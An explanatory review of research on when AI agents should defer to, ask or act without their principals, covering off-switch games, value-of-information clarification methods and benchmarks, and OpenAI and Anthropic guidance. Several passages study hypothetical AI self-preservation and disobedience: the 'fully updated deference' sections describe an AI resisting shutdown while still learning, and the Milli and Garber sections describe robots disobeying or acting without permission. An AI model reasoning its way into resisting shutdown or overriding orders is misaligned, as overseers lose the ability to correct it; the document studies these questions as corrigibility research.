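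Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 such games, each with 30 noisy comparisons. An agent that kept only the single most probable utility function never deferred. Agents that kept a probability distribution over utility functions did defer, and three ways of calculating that distribution gave fairly similar results. The first agent had the same evidence but discarded the uncertainty that would have made the principal's decision valuable.

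Benavoli and colleagues added a penalty for each message and got a version of Howard's rule, under which an agent with no uncertainty should never defer, even to a principal who makes no mistakes. They assume that the agent and the principal share the same prior, which they consider unlikely in real applications.

### Asking for a fact or handing over a decision

In the original game, the principal knows everything relevant to the decision, but an agent often knows something the principal doesn't, such as what a piece of code will do. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies this case with an example about deleting files. The principal's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the principal knows which. The agent has file-deletion code written for one of the two versions, and only the agent knows which. All four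 combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0.

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (computer crashes) |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 (files stay) | +5 |

If the agent always defers, the principal has to decide without knowing which code it is. Running unknown code on version 1.0 has an average payoff of −1, so the principal refuses. On version 2.0 the average is 2, so the principal approves. Always deferring therefore has an average payoff of 1 over all four combinations.

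Garber and colleagues showed that an agent can serve its principal better by sometimes acting without permission than by always deferring, even when the two share a goal and the principal reasons perfectly. Here, the agent should run the code for version 1.0 at once, since the worst outcome is that the files stay where they are, and defer only when it has the code for version 2.0. A principal who knows this policy can infer that any proposed code is for version 2.0, and approves it only if the system is running that version. The average payoff rises to 1.75.

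Asking directly works even better. By asking which version the computer runs, the agent can run the code if the versions match and hold off if they don't.

| What the agent does | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Decides alone | 0.5 |
| Always defers | 1 |
| Runs code for version 1.0 at once and defers on code for version 2.0 | 1.75 |
| Asks which version the computer runs, then decides | 2 |

The agent could also tell the principal which code it has and let the principal decide, which again gives 2. Garber and colleagues proved a more general result. If the principal can share all its observations with the agent, some best strategy has the agent never defer, and if the agent can share all its observations with the principal, some best strategy has the agent always defer. It makes no difference who decides when communication is complete and free, both reason perfectly, and they have the same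 goals.

Who decides does matter when one of these conditions fails. A principal may recognise a bad plan without being able to explain in advance what would make a plan bad, which favours a proposal. A principal may also be unable to follow the technical details, which favours a question about something they do know. A proposal can also expose the agent's own mistakes. If the principal answers "only the old server" and the agent has the wrong machine in mind, the question has not prevented the error, but a list of the files the agent is about to delete might.

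How often an agent defers is a poor basis for judging it. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, Garber and colleagues compared a principal who sees only the first digit of the version number with one who sees the whole number. The better-informed principal gets a higher average payoff, 4/3 instead of 1, but the agent defers less often because it now gets the best payoff by running one type of code without permission. Garber and colleagues add that a payoff function may leave out some of what people care about. An agent that bypasses the principal to maximise that function could therefore still do something the principal would object to.

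### When the agent has nothing left to learn

If deferring is valuable only because the principal knows something the agent doesn't, that value should disappear as the agent learns. The objection known as *fully updated deference* starts here. In Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an AI considers three possible goals equally likely. It begins to pursue the first, and its programmers move towards the shutdown button. The AI concludes that the first goal was wrong and that the other two are equally likely.

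Suppose fully achieving the right goal is worth 10, a compromise between the two remaining goals is worth 5, and the programmers would achieve 7 without the AI's help. Letting them shut the AI down is then better than having it pursue the compromise. But the AI can do better still if it avoids shutdown, studies people to find out which of the two goals is right, and then achieves that goal fully. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

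Permanent uncertainty would not solve the problem. If an AI has gathered all the evidence it can and still considers several goals possible, it can only average over them, weighting each by its probability. It then behaves exactly like an AI with one fixed goal.

Freedman and Gleave show that the prospect of learning more can lead an agent to ignore a shutdown instruction, even in a simple game. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the agent has two possible actions. It proposes the first, and the principal tells it to shut off. If there were only one round, the agent would obey. With 99 rounds left, it does better to stay on, do nothing for the moment and then propose the second action. Letting the principal also say "wait" fixes this. A principal who wants to hear another proposal can say "wait", so an instruction to shut off implies that the second action isn't worth doing either.

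Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange between Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about the objection. Its example is an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI doesn't know the colour, so it has a reason to ask. Once it learns that the colour is red, it makes red paperclips, and nobody can stop it.

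Russell replied that "keep observing" is itself an action that the agent can propose. By the original theorem, the agent should announce that it plans to keep observing and let the principal switch it off, unless it is certain what the principal will decide. He also argued that the paperclip example depends on an absurd prior that gives zero probability to every goal except paperclips in various colours. With a broad prior, the agent would act cautiously, ask permission and gradually learn what people want. Even if the prior excluded people's exact goal, an agent that found a goal giving them 99.9% of the possible benefit would probably serve them much better than they could serve themselves.

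Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops investigating when it no longer expects more evidence to be worth collecting, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects any learning rule people currently know how to write down to end up far from human values. Even an AI produced by a perfect rule would not accept being switched off, though nobody would need to switch it off.

Russell's first reply is correct under the assumptions of the off-switch game. If the agent expects the principal to judge "keep observing" correctly, it loses nothing by letting the principal decide. Arbital's AI resists only because it expects the programmers to shut it down when it estimates that staying on would achieve more of what they want. To the AI, the programmers are in the same position as the toddler in the car.

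Whether that estimate is right depends on the prior. If the prior includes the true goal and the AI has learned correctly, shutting it down would be a mistake. If the prior excludes the true goal and everything close to it, the programmers may be trying to shut the AI down because it is about to do something terrible. The AI would still treat their decision as an error, and no further evidence would lead it to the excluded goal. People would most need the off switch in this case, and uncertainty about the remaining goals would not make the AI respect it. The objection therefore shows that uncertainty does not protect against a badly wrong prior. It applies much less to an agent with a reasonable prior and a lot still to learn, such as one that has just received an ambiguous instruction about log files.

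The exchange did not settle how wrong a realistic prior would be. In a reply to the original game, summarised in MIRI's *New paper*, Ryan Carey argued that obedience to shutdown commands should not depend on getting an entire prior right.

### Obedience as the agent learns

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a related problem in which a person gives a robot an order in every round. The robot uses the orders to estimate what the person wants, then decides whether to follow the latest one. Milli and colleagues proved that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person never gives a bad one. Otherwise the robot can do better by acting on its estimate, and it obeys less as it learns, until it follows an order only when that order is the best choice. If the robot's model is correct, the person benefits from this decline in obedience.

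A robot that sometimes disobeys can do harm if its model of what makes an action valuable is wrong. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, the value of each action depended on several features. When they removed some of these features from the robot's model, the robot disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than one that followed every order. When they added irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it would have with the correct model, but it still did better than one that always obeyed. They therefore recommend erring towards a model with too many features.

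They also tested a safeguard in which the robot checks its own model. The robot obeys the first ten orders whatever it thinks of them. For each one, it works out whether it would have obeyed if that order had been its only evidence. With a good model, it should almost always find that it would have, because nearly any sensible order is the best choice under some possible goal. If it often finds that it would have disobeyed, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this improved the results when features were missing and did no lasting harm when they weren't. However, the check detects a wrong model only if some orders look like mistakes under every goal the robot considers. The paperclip AI might pass the check if people's early orders were all about colour.

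Another approach is to make deference an objective in its own right instead of deriving it from uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) describes an agent with five separate objectives: deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, limiting its side effects and doing its task. They are weighted so that success at the task can never make up for a failure to defer. The paper proves that the agent accepts shutdown in a single round of a partially observable off-switch game, and that the probability of a safety violation over many rounds is limited even if the agent has learned each objective slightly wrong. Such an agent has a reason to defer even when it is certain that it will learn nothing new from the principal's decision.

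## Can a language-model agent calculate what a question is worth?

Howard's contractor knew the range of possible costs, the range of rival bids and the profit from every outcome. An agent that has just received an ambiguous instruction has no such numbers. Researchers have built agents that prompt a language model to estimate each number they need, then apply Howard's rule. Dong and colleagues tested one such method, and Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) tested another, called REVOIR, in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Both methods use a standard formula, and the difficulty is in estimating its inputs.

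### One calculation, step by step

Suppose an agent has to "clear out the old log files", and asking a question takes one minute of the principal's time. The calculation is as follows, with small differences between the two methods.

1. **List the possible intents.** The model writes down three: delete every log over thirty days old, delete only the old server's logs, or delete only the logs of a finished project.
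2. **Weight them.** The model scores how well each intent fits the conversation, from 0 to 10. Scores of 6, 3 and 1 become probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%.
3. **Score the actions.** The right deletion saves ten minutes. Deleting by age loses an hour if the principal meant something else, and the two narrower deletions gain nothing if they are wrong. The best action for now is to delete the old server's logs, which saves an expected three minutes.
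4. **Propose questions.** The model suggests "Should I go by the age of the files?" and "Do you mean only the old server?"
5. **Simulate the answers.** For each intent, the model predicts how a principal with that intent would reply. It expects a "yes" to the age question from a principal who meant age, and a "no" from the others.
6. **Re-weight and score again.** After a "yes" to the age question, the agent would be sure of the principal's meaning and save ten minutes. After a "no", it would be 75% sure that the principal meant the server and expect to save 7.5. The average is nine minutes, so the question is worth six.
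7. **Subtract the cost, then ask or act.** The age question has a net value of five minutes, so the agent asks it.

The server question is worth only one minute. If the answer were "no", the agent would be 86% sure that the principal meant age, which is still not sure enough to risk deleting by age.

When the reply comes, the agent repeats the calculation. If the principal says "yes" to the age question, the agent deletes by age. If the principal says "no", asking which of the other two sets of logs to delete is worth 2.5 minutes, so the agent asks again. This is a *one-step rule*, because the agent values each question as if no further question could follow.

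### Which numbers the model supplies

The table shows where each number comes from in Dong and colleagues' guessing games and in REVOIR's question-answering task.

| Quantity | Dong and colleagues | Nguyen-Hien and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Possible intents | Researchers supply a fixed list | Model writes five |
| Probability of each intent | Model states it | Model scores each intent from 0 to 10 |
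| Candidate questions | Model writes five | Model writes five |
| Likely answers | Model predicts them | Model predicts them |
| Probabilities after an answer | Model states them afresh | Model scores the intents afresh |
| Value of each outcome | Researchers set 1 or 10 points for a correct guess | Model scores a draft answer against each intent |
| Query cost | Researchers set a charge per question | Researchers set a charge for exceeding a word budget |

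In REVOIR's question-answering task, the model makes up everything except the query cost, including an estimate of how good its own answer would be, which it makes without seeing the correct one.

The proof about free information requires the posteriors to average to the prior. When a language model estimates new probabilities separately after each imagined answer, nothing ensures that they will.

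In the original log-file example, with two readings and 90% confidence in the age reading, a question to a colleague who is right only 55% of the time is worth nothing. But suppose the model's confidence changes too much with each imagined reply, rising to 99% after "by age" and falling to 40% after "the old server". Weighted by the probability of each reply, these posteriors average about 72%, when they should average 90%, the prior. The calculated value of the question would then be nearly five minutes instead of zero. A developer could check for this error by comparing the weighted average of the imagined posteriors with the prior.

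Choosing the question with the highest estimated value can also lead the agent to overestimate what asking is worth. If five questions are all worthless and the model's estimates of their value contain random errors, the highest estimate will usually be above zero.

### Guessing games, flights and shopping

Dong and colleagues ran their agent on four tasks with two models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In two guessing games, the agent asked yes-or-no questions to identify one of 100 animals, for 1 point, or one of 15 diseases, for 10 points. In a flight task, it saw which flights a user had chosen in five earlier rounds and had to pick which of three new options the user would prefer. In a shopping task, it bought products from a simulated website. The researchers had removed details such as size and colour from its shopping instructions.

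The researchers compared the value-of-information agent with four simpler agents. One never asked, one always asked a fixed number of questions, one decided for itself when it was ready to act, and one asked until its stated confidence reached a cut-off. The researchers tried several settings for the fixed number and the cut-off and used the best. The value-of-information agent needed no tuning, but it had to know the points at stake and the charge for each question.

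By Dong and colleagues' count, the value-of-information agent matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. With GPT-4.1, it asked 1.5 questions on average in the flight task and earned the same reward as an agent that always asked four. It was also better at judging when to stop asking questions in the disease task, where it asked 8.1 and got 78% of diagnoses right. The agent that decided for itself when to stop asked 6.3 and got 53% right.

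The value-of-information method led by only a small margin in some comparisons and scored lower in a few. With a penalty of 0.01 points per question, GPT-4.1 scored 14.14 on the combined guessing games using the method and 14.40 by always asking the maximum number of questions. On the shopping task, where the penalty was 0.05, it scored 0.52 with the method and 0.54 by never asking.

The clearest losses came when Dong and colleagues raised the charge for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the combined guessing games.

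| Charge per question | Value-of-information agent | Best alternative | What the best alternative did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | Asked until 90% confident |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | Asked until 90% confident |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | Always asked five questions |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | Asked until 50% confident |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | Never asked |

The researchers picked the best alternative at each charge after seeing the scores, which gave it an advantage. But this does not explain the result at 0.20. An agent that applies Howard's rule with correct estimates should, on average, do at least as well as one that never asks, whatever the charge. Unless the loss was bad luck, Gemini was asking questions that were worth less than the charge.

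### Signs of overvalued questions

Separate results for the animal game support the same conclusion. With a charge of 0.05 points per question, Gemini asked an average of 4.2 questions per game, which lost it 0.21 points, and guessed correctly 15% of the time, which earned it 0.15. It would have scored higher by guessing immediately. GPT-4.1 asked 11.5 questions but guessed correctly 74% of the time, for a net gain of 0.17 points.

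A sample game from Dong and colleagues shows how large the error can be. The agent valued its opening question, "Is the animal a mammal?", at 0.26 points. If all 100 animals are equally likely, a yes-or-no answer can at most double the chance of an immediate correct guess, from 1% to 2%. Under the one-step rule, the question was therefore worth at most 0.01 points, well below the 0.05 points deducted for asking it.

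An agent with accurate estimates would also have made a mistake, by not asking. A single answer is nearly useless in this game, but a dozen together usually identify the animal. The one-step rule undervalues each question because it leaves out the questions that could follow. The model's exaggerated estimates may have made up for that omission when the penalty for asking was small, and become harmful only when it was large.

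The errors go in both directions. On the flight task, Dong and colleagues told one version of the GPT-4.1 agent that the penalty for each question was 0.01 and another that it was 0.05. When the actual penalty was 0.05 for both, the version told 0.01 scored 0.28 and the version told 0.05 scored 0.25. The correctly informed version had asked too few questions, which suggests that it undervalued them.

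### REVOIR on ambiguous questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions, each with a list of possible meanings. One question is who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several remakes. A simulated user was given the intended meaning and answered the agent's questions. Another model then rated the agent's final answer from 0 to 1.

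The main comparison was with ReAct, a common agent design that alternates written reasoning with actions and lets the model decide when to ask. With Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR answered more accurately than every ReAct variant when the conversation ended with the agent's answer.

REVOIR's advantage was slight with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Answering at once scored 0.495, and a version that saw the correct answer and rephrased it scored 0.619. REVOIR scored 0.540 with 3.1 questions per conversation and plain ReAct scored 0.541 with 3.8, but REVOIR processed more than five times as much text. REVOIR's best score was 0.553. An agent that sampled twenty ReAct responses and took a vote on whether to ask reached 0.564, but it processed over three times as much text as REVOIR did at its most compute-intensive setting.

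Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also built a version of REVOIR that valued questions by expected information gain instead of the improvement in the answer. Everything else stayed the same, including the penalty for long messages. With Llama-3.1-8B and the largest word budget, this version asked nine questions and scored 0.536. REVOIR scored 0.537 with two questions under the smallest budget. The information-gain version kept asking while its probabilities were still sharpening, even though its answers were no longer improving.

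More reasoning did not lead ReAct agents to ask more. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, from none to very high. Above the low setting, the model asked for very few clarifications, and its accuracy rose only slightly and unevenly. They suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer instead of considering whether it had understood the question. Other reasoning models showed a similar pattern. REVOIR ran on GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning switched off, so its advantage came from the explicit calculation.

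An agent can also handle ambiguity by covering every likely meaning in one answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often did this, for example by listing the actors from each version of the film. People in Tsvilodub and colleagues' experiment did the same when the list of drinks was short. With more than minimal reasoning, Gemini's direct answers scored higher than any method that asked questions, but the model that rated them did not penalise length, so the scores ignored the effort of reading a long list. Listing every meaning is also impossible when the agent has to delete something.

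### When the principal can correct the agent

In another version of the test, the simulated user could reject an answer and explain what was wrong. Acting then produces information too, so REVOIR adds the expected benefit of a correction to the value of acting. It estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the probability of the most likely intent.

Suppose the agent in the log-file example only moves files to a folder, and can restore them from there without losing anything. Asking a question always takes one minute of the principal's time. Acting takes none unless the agent has guessed wrong, in which case the principal spends two minutes correcting it. Acting therefore takes less of the principal's time on average whenever the agent is more than 50% sure.

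REVOIR asked fewer questions when the user could correct its answer, as it should. With Llama-3.1-8B and a fairly large word budget, it asked 5.2 questions per conversation when its answer was final and 2.4 when the user could correct it. With correction allowed, it received 1.2 corrections and its score rose from 0.550 to 0.569. With the smallest budget, its questions fell from 1.9 to 1.0, but corrections brought the total number of clarifications to 2.2.

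ReAct's question count instead rose from 3.8 to 4.5, even though the agent was told in its prompt that the user would correct mistakes and that it could therefore answer sooner. The information-gain version of REVOIR also tended to need more clarifications in total. At its best setting, it scored 0.577, slightly higher than REVOIR, but needed 6.9 clarifications.

### REVOIR on household preferences

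The other test, ADAPT, simulates a kitchen with more than 230 objects. The agent must prepare a meal for someone with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the percentage of those preferences that the finished meal satisfies. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with published results for the same model, Llama-3.1-70B. The figures below are for people whose preferences the agent had not seen, either in training or in its prompt.

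| Agent | Preferences satisfied | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 29% | 0 |
| ReAct | 37% | 2.4 |
| Fine-tuned to ask useful questions (Reflection-DPO) | 43% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 51% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 50% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, with examples of other people's preferences | 56% | 2.0 |
| Knows all the preferences | 66% | 0 |

When the examples in the prompt included the person being served, REVOIR satisfied 59% of preferences, compared with 44% for the fine-tuned agent on people it had seen in training. In both settings, REVOIR asked about a fifth as many questions, even though it had to ask them all before starting work while the other agents could ask at any point.

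The way REVOIR represented the person's preferences mattered as much as the formula. The version in the table kept a separate probability for each preference. Another version used the same formula but assigned probabilities to complete profiles, each a list of several preferences. Without examples, the profile version satisfied only 33% of the unseen people's preferences, fewer than ReAct, though it asked roughly as many questions as the version in the table. A person may share some preferences with several profiles and match none of them exactly, so probabilities for whole profiles can be a poor guide to what to ask.

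The query cost does little to explain why REVOIR stopped after about two questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set it at 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference is worth 1, and an agent that knew all the preferences satisfied ten percentage points more of them than REVOIR did. Either REVOIR could not have used further answers, or it underestimated their value.

### Methods that leave out the stakes

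Other researchers have used simpler measures of a question's worth. In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) choose questions by expected information gain. Their agent generates a set of possible solutions and several questions, works out what answer each solution implies for each question, and asks the question whose answers would divide the solutions most evenly.

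In a game of guessing animals, this method worked better than prompting the model for a good question. It worked better when the agent treated all candidate animals as equally likely than when it used the model's own probabilities. In programming tasks, where the questions were test cases that a user could confirm or reject, the method produced more correct code from the same number of questions. The advantage was smaller for more capable models, which asked better questions unaided.

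Kobalczyk and colleagues' method chooses which question to ask, but they leave open when the agent should stop asking. Their formula subtracts a cost for each question, but in the experiments this cost was the same for every question, so it could not affect the choice.

Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, narrow the problem to software commands with blanks to fill in. If a user asks the paper's agent, SAGE-Agent, to "call Alex from work" and only one Alex has a work number, the blank has only one possible value and the agent doesn't need to ask. If several values are possible, the agent treats them as equally likely. It values a question by how much it expects the answer to raise the probability of the most likely command.

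This is the value of information if every correct command is worth 1 and every wrong one 0, so SAGE-Agent treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suri and colleagues mention a user who says "cancel my subscription" and might mean a pause or a permanent cancellation, but their formula gives the same weight to pausing by mistake as to cancelling by mistake. It explicitly penalizes a question only if the agent has already asked about the same blank. The agent stops asking when the best question would raise the probability of its most likely command by less than a tenth.

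On ambiguous requests, SAGE-Agent with GPT-4o got 60% of commands fully right with 1.4 questions per task. Suri and colleagues' adaptation of Kobalczyk's method got 46% right with 3.4 questions, and a ReAct agent that could see the permitted values got 56% right with 2.6. But SAGE-Agent averaged 1.1 questions on requests that already contained all the necessary information.

Training can replace much of the calculation. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a small model learns to ask questions on behalf of a larger agent. After each question and answer, the researchers measure how much the exchange raised the probability that the small model assigns, word by word, to the user's true goal. That increase is the reward, and not asking earns zero. The method needs the true goal only during training.

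Deng and colleagues trained the small model on simulated shop customers and tested it on new shop tasks and on airline bookings. The average success rate across five agents rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, and the model asked about 1.2 questions per task. A larger model without this training asked more than twice as many questions and slightly lowered the success rate.

Clarifying the goal could not have fixed most of the failures. When Deng and colleagues gave one of the agents the user's full instructions from the start, its success rate rose from 15.4% to only 18%. The rate reached 17.8% with the trained model asking questions.

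Deng and colleagues also found that too many questions could make the same agent worse. As they raised the number of questions it could ask, its success rate rose from about 15% to over 21%, then levelled off or fell. They suggest that long exchanges distract the agent. The guarantee about free information does not apply to such an agent, because a question can lower its performance even if the principal is happy to answer it.

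### What simulated users and assigned costs leave untested

All these conversation experiments used simulated users or automatic answers. The simulated users usually had a written statement of what they wanted, replied at once and never lost patience. Real users may not have decided what they want and may take hours to reply.

The instructions given to a simulated user can also change the result. Deng and colleagues had to instruct theirs to reveal details only when asked a specific, relevant question. A more helpful simulated user would reveal the goal after almost any question, so the model being trained could earn a high reward without learning to ask well.

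Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked their simulated user in two ways. First, they had it give non-answers such as "I don't remember exactly" to 20% of the agent's questions, which REVOIR did not account for. REVOIR still gave the most accurate answers when its answer ended the conversation. Second, nine people who had not talked to the agent themselves read finished conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but rejected only eight of the 18 answers it had rejected. Real users might therefore correct the agent less often than the simulated user did, sometimes because they accept an answer that does not match what they meant.

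The penalty for asking a question is also an assumption. Dong and colleagues deducted the same number of points for every question and noted that measuring the real burden on people is an unsolved problem. With Gemini, the size of the penalty changed how the methods ranked. The value-of-information agent had the highest score when the penalty was 0.05 points per question, but scored below a simple confidence cut-off when it was 0.10. If a correct animal guess stood for a task that saves the principal ten minutes, those penalties would equal 30 seconds and one minute.

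## What are today's agents told about asking, and what do they do?

The researchers in these experiments set the penalty for each question. The companies that sell AI agents instead describe in words when their models should ask, and they leave the model to do most of the weighing of whether a question is worth asking.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) includes an example much like the log files, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, the model should consider which of its actions depend on an assumption about what the user wants, and "ask clarifying questions as appropriate".

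An action is sensitive to an assumption if a different action would be better when the assumption is false. Howard's rule starts from the same point, because an answer that can't change the action has no value. The words "as appropriate" are the only guidance on how to weigh the chance that the assumption is wrong, the harm a mistake would do and the time a question would take from the user. They don't help a model that is 95% sure which logs the user meant decide whether 95% is enough.

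OpenAI addresses the stakes elsewhere in its guidance. In the October 2025 version, it asks for "extra care" with actions that are hard or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two principles that it added for agents in September 2025. An agent should stay within the scope of autonomy that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, which includes the permitted actions, subgoals and costs. It should also minimise and disclose irreversible actions and prefer reversible ones.

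An agent can make a question unnecessary by choosing a reversible action. If it moves the old logs to a folder instead of deleting them, it can usually act on its best guess, because a mistake is easy to undo.

OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says that models now need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the model should cover every meaning of an ambiguous question if it can. It should also seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative, and check with users who might not endorse their request on reflection.

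That last case differs from the log files, because the instruction is clear and the doubt is about whether the user will regret the action. In OpenAI's example of an angry email, the model can point out that the user may regret sending it, but should not treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision already made. An agent that simply maximised expected utility would overrule the user and refuse to send the email once it was confident enough that they would regret it.

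Users can change some of these defaults. The Model Spec gives each instruction a level of authority, from *root*, which no user or developer can override, down to *guideline*, which context alone can override. According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an earlier version listed stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions as a guideline. A model could therefore ask less if a user's history suggested they didn't want questions.

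In October 2026 OpenAI moved the principle on side effects from root to user level, so users can now explicitly waive it. Mowshowitz regretted the change but reported an AI model's opinion that it made no practical difference. Letting the user judge the stakes makes sense when only the user would suffer from a mistake. If the old logs belong to a colleague, the user's waiver doesn't account for the colleague's loss.

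The model may have no way to detect whether anyone can answer. Developers often build OpenAI's models into their own software, and OpenAI noted that the model cannot detect in that setting whether there is an end user separate from the developer. The software may also expect output in a precise format, so a question that a person could answer in one minute in a chat could make the program fail.

### Anthropic's guidance for Claude

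Anthropic's *Claude’s constitution* (2026) plays a similar role for Claude models. Anthropic distinguishes between guiding a model with clear rules and decision procedures and cultivating good judgment and sound values that it can apply in context. An asking threshold is a decision procedure. Mowshowitz says the constitution emphasises character and virtue, whereas OpenAI emphasises rules of action.

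A commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, also quoted more specific guidance from a Claude prompt about when to act and when to clarify. According to this guidance, when a request leaves out minor details, the person typically wants "a reasonable attempt now, not to be interviewed first". This accounts for the stakes, through the word "minor", and for the burden on the user, but not for how likely the attempt is to be wrong. It also leaves Claude to decide which details are minor. In the log-file instruction, for example, the meaning of "old" looks minor but determines which records are kept.

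The commenter disliked the guidance. They have the model interview them before it starts any work, because otherwise their intent gets lost in the conversation. Questions are little burden to this user, so a default that suits people in a hurry makes the model ask them too few.

OpenAI has also presented fewer exchanges as an improvement. In its March 2026 release notes for GPT-5.4 Thinking, it promised results "with less back and forth". The model can show a plan at the start, which the user can correct while it works. Because the model doesn't wait for approval, the user doesn't have to reply if the plan is right, but has to read it in time to correct any mistakes.

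Written guidance is weak evidence of how agents behave. OpenAI said in 2025 that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented tests of how closely models follow it.

### How much a missing detail matters

How often an agent asks means little unless we know what the answers were worth. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues estimated that value directly in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), using 84 tasks from LHAW. LHAW, a 2026 benchmark by Pu and colleagues, has 285 long tasks with part of the instructions removed. The missing part may be the *goal* (what to produce), an *input* (which data to use), a *constraint* (a rule or limit) or the *context*.

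Gulati and colleagues ran agents on the incomplete instructions, the complete ones, and the incomplete ones with the missing part supplied during the work. They switched off the agents' ability to ask, so the results measure the value of the information, not the agents' skill at asking for it. The agents used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, on one set of tasks, DeepSeek V3.2. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas tests the use of software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro tests repairs to real code.

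| Tasks and missing part | Never supplied | Supplied a tenth of the way through | Complete from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 40% | 78% | 80% |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 33% | 46% | 57% |
| MCP-Atlas, constraint | 12% | 13–17% at any point | 12% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 56% | 81% | 81% |

If a successful task saves the principal an hour and a failed one does no harm, an early answer about the goal is worth about 23 minutes, and one about the input is worth about eight. On MCP-Atlas, answers about missing constraints were worth essentially nothing, because the agents did no better when they had the complete instructions. Answers about similar gaps in the code-repair tasks were worth about 15 minutes.

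These figures are rough. Some rows are based on few tasks, and a principal who gets only one attempt may see a different gain. The calculation also leaves out damage from failed attempts. Counting that damage would make the answers worth more. Even so, the differences are large enough that an agent should not ask about every gap it finds. It should usually ask if it doesn't know what it is supposed to produce.

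### How often agents ask

Gulati and colleagues then gave three of the models a tool for asking questions and ran each on 100 sessions of simulated office work, drawn from seven tasks with a missing goal or input. If a model asked a question, a simulated user supplied the missing information.

GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the two models that asked did so for the first time 43% and 50% of the way through the work. All three models date from late 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

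The models faced the same tasks, so differences in the value of the missing information cannot explain such a wide range. Without the missing detail, agents fail some of the tasks. In a second group they produce something valid that the user didn't intend, and in a third they succeed anyway. Never asking can be right for the third group, but for the other two it makes sense only if interrupting the user is worse than getting the task wrong.

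Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", but the fact that it asked in 52% of sessions does not show this, since every session had something missing. If the three kinds of task were equally common, the missing detail would have mattered in about two thirds of sessions, more than the share in which GPT-5.2 asked. To tell whether it asked too often, we would need to know in which sessions it asked.

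Even a vague question got the models the missing information, so the experiment measured whether they asked, but not how well they chose what to ask.

### Failing to notice that something is missing

An agent can wrongly decide not to ask because it is already too sure what an instruction means. If it gives one reading a probability of 100%, it will calculate that asking is worth nothing, however serious a mistake would be.

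*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from the company Scale AI, tests whether agents find gaps as they work. Each task contains *blockers*, which are missing details, ambiguous requests or contradictory information that human reviewers have confirmed. An agent can find them only by exploring the task, not by reading the instructions carefully at the start. The researchers found that leading coding agents could solve complex tasks with complete information but did very badly when the specification was incomplete. In one common failure, an agent formed a confident but wrong belief and never detected a gap.

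Huang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, found that models rarely mistook an incomplete problem for a complete one. Their benchmark, MT-InfoSeek (2026), contains 5,251 problems from mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. In most of them, the facts and the rules connecting them are explicit, so the researchers can work out exactly what is missing. One problem comes down to this equation:

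F₃ = 3C − F₁ − 25

The model has to find F₃ without being given C or F₁. Even if it is told that C is 40, the answer is still 95 − F₁, so it needs both values. The smallest number of missing values that would settle the answer is therefore two, which the researchers call the problem's *degree of underspecification*.

The two benchmarks' results are compatible. Huang and colleagues gave the model a small, self-contained problem and asked how much information was missing. In HiL-Bench, the agent has to notice a gap while doing something else, without being told to look for one. Models seem to be much better at recognising missing information when asked to look for it.

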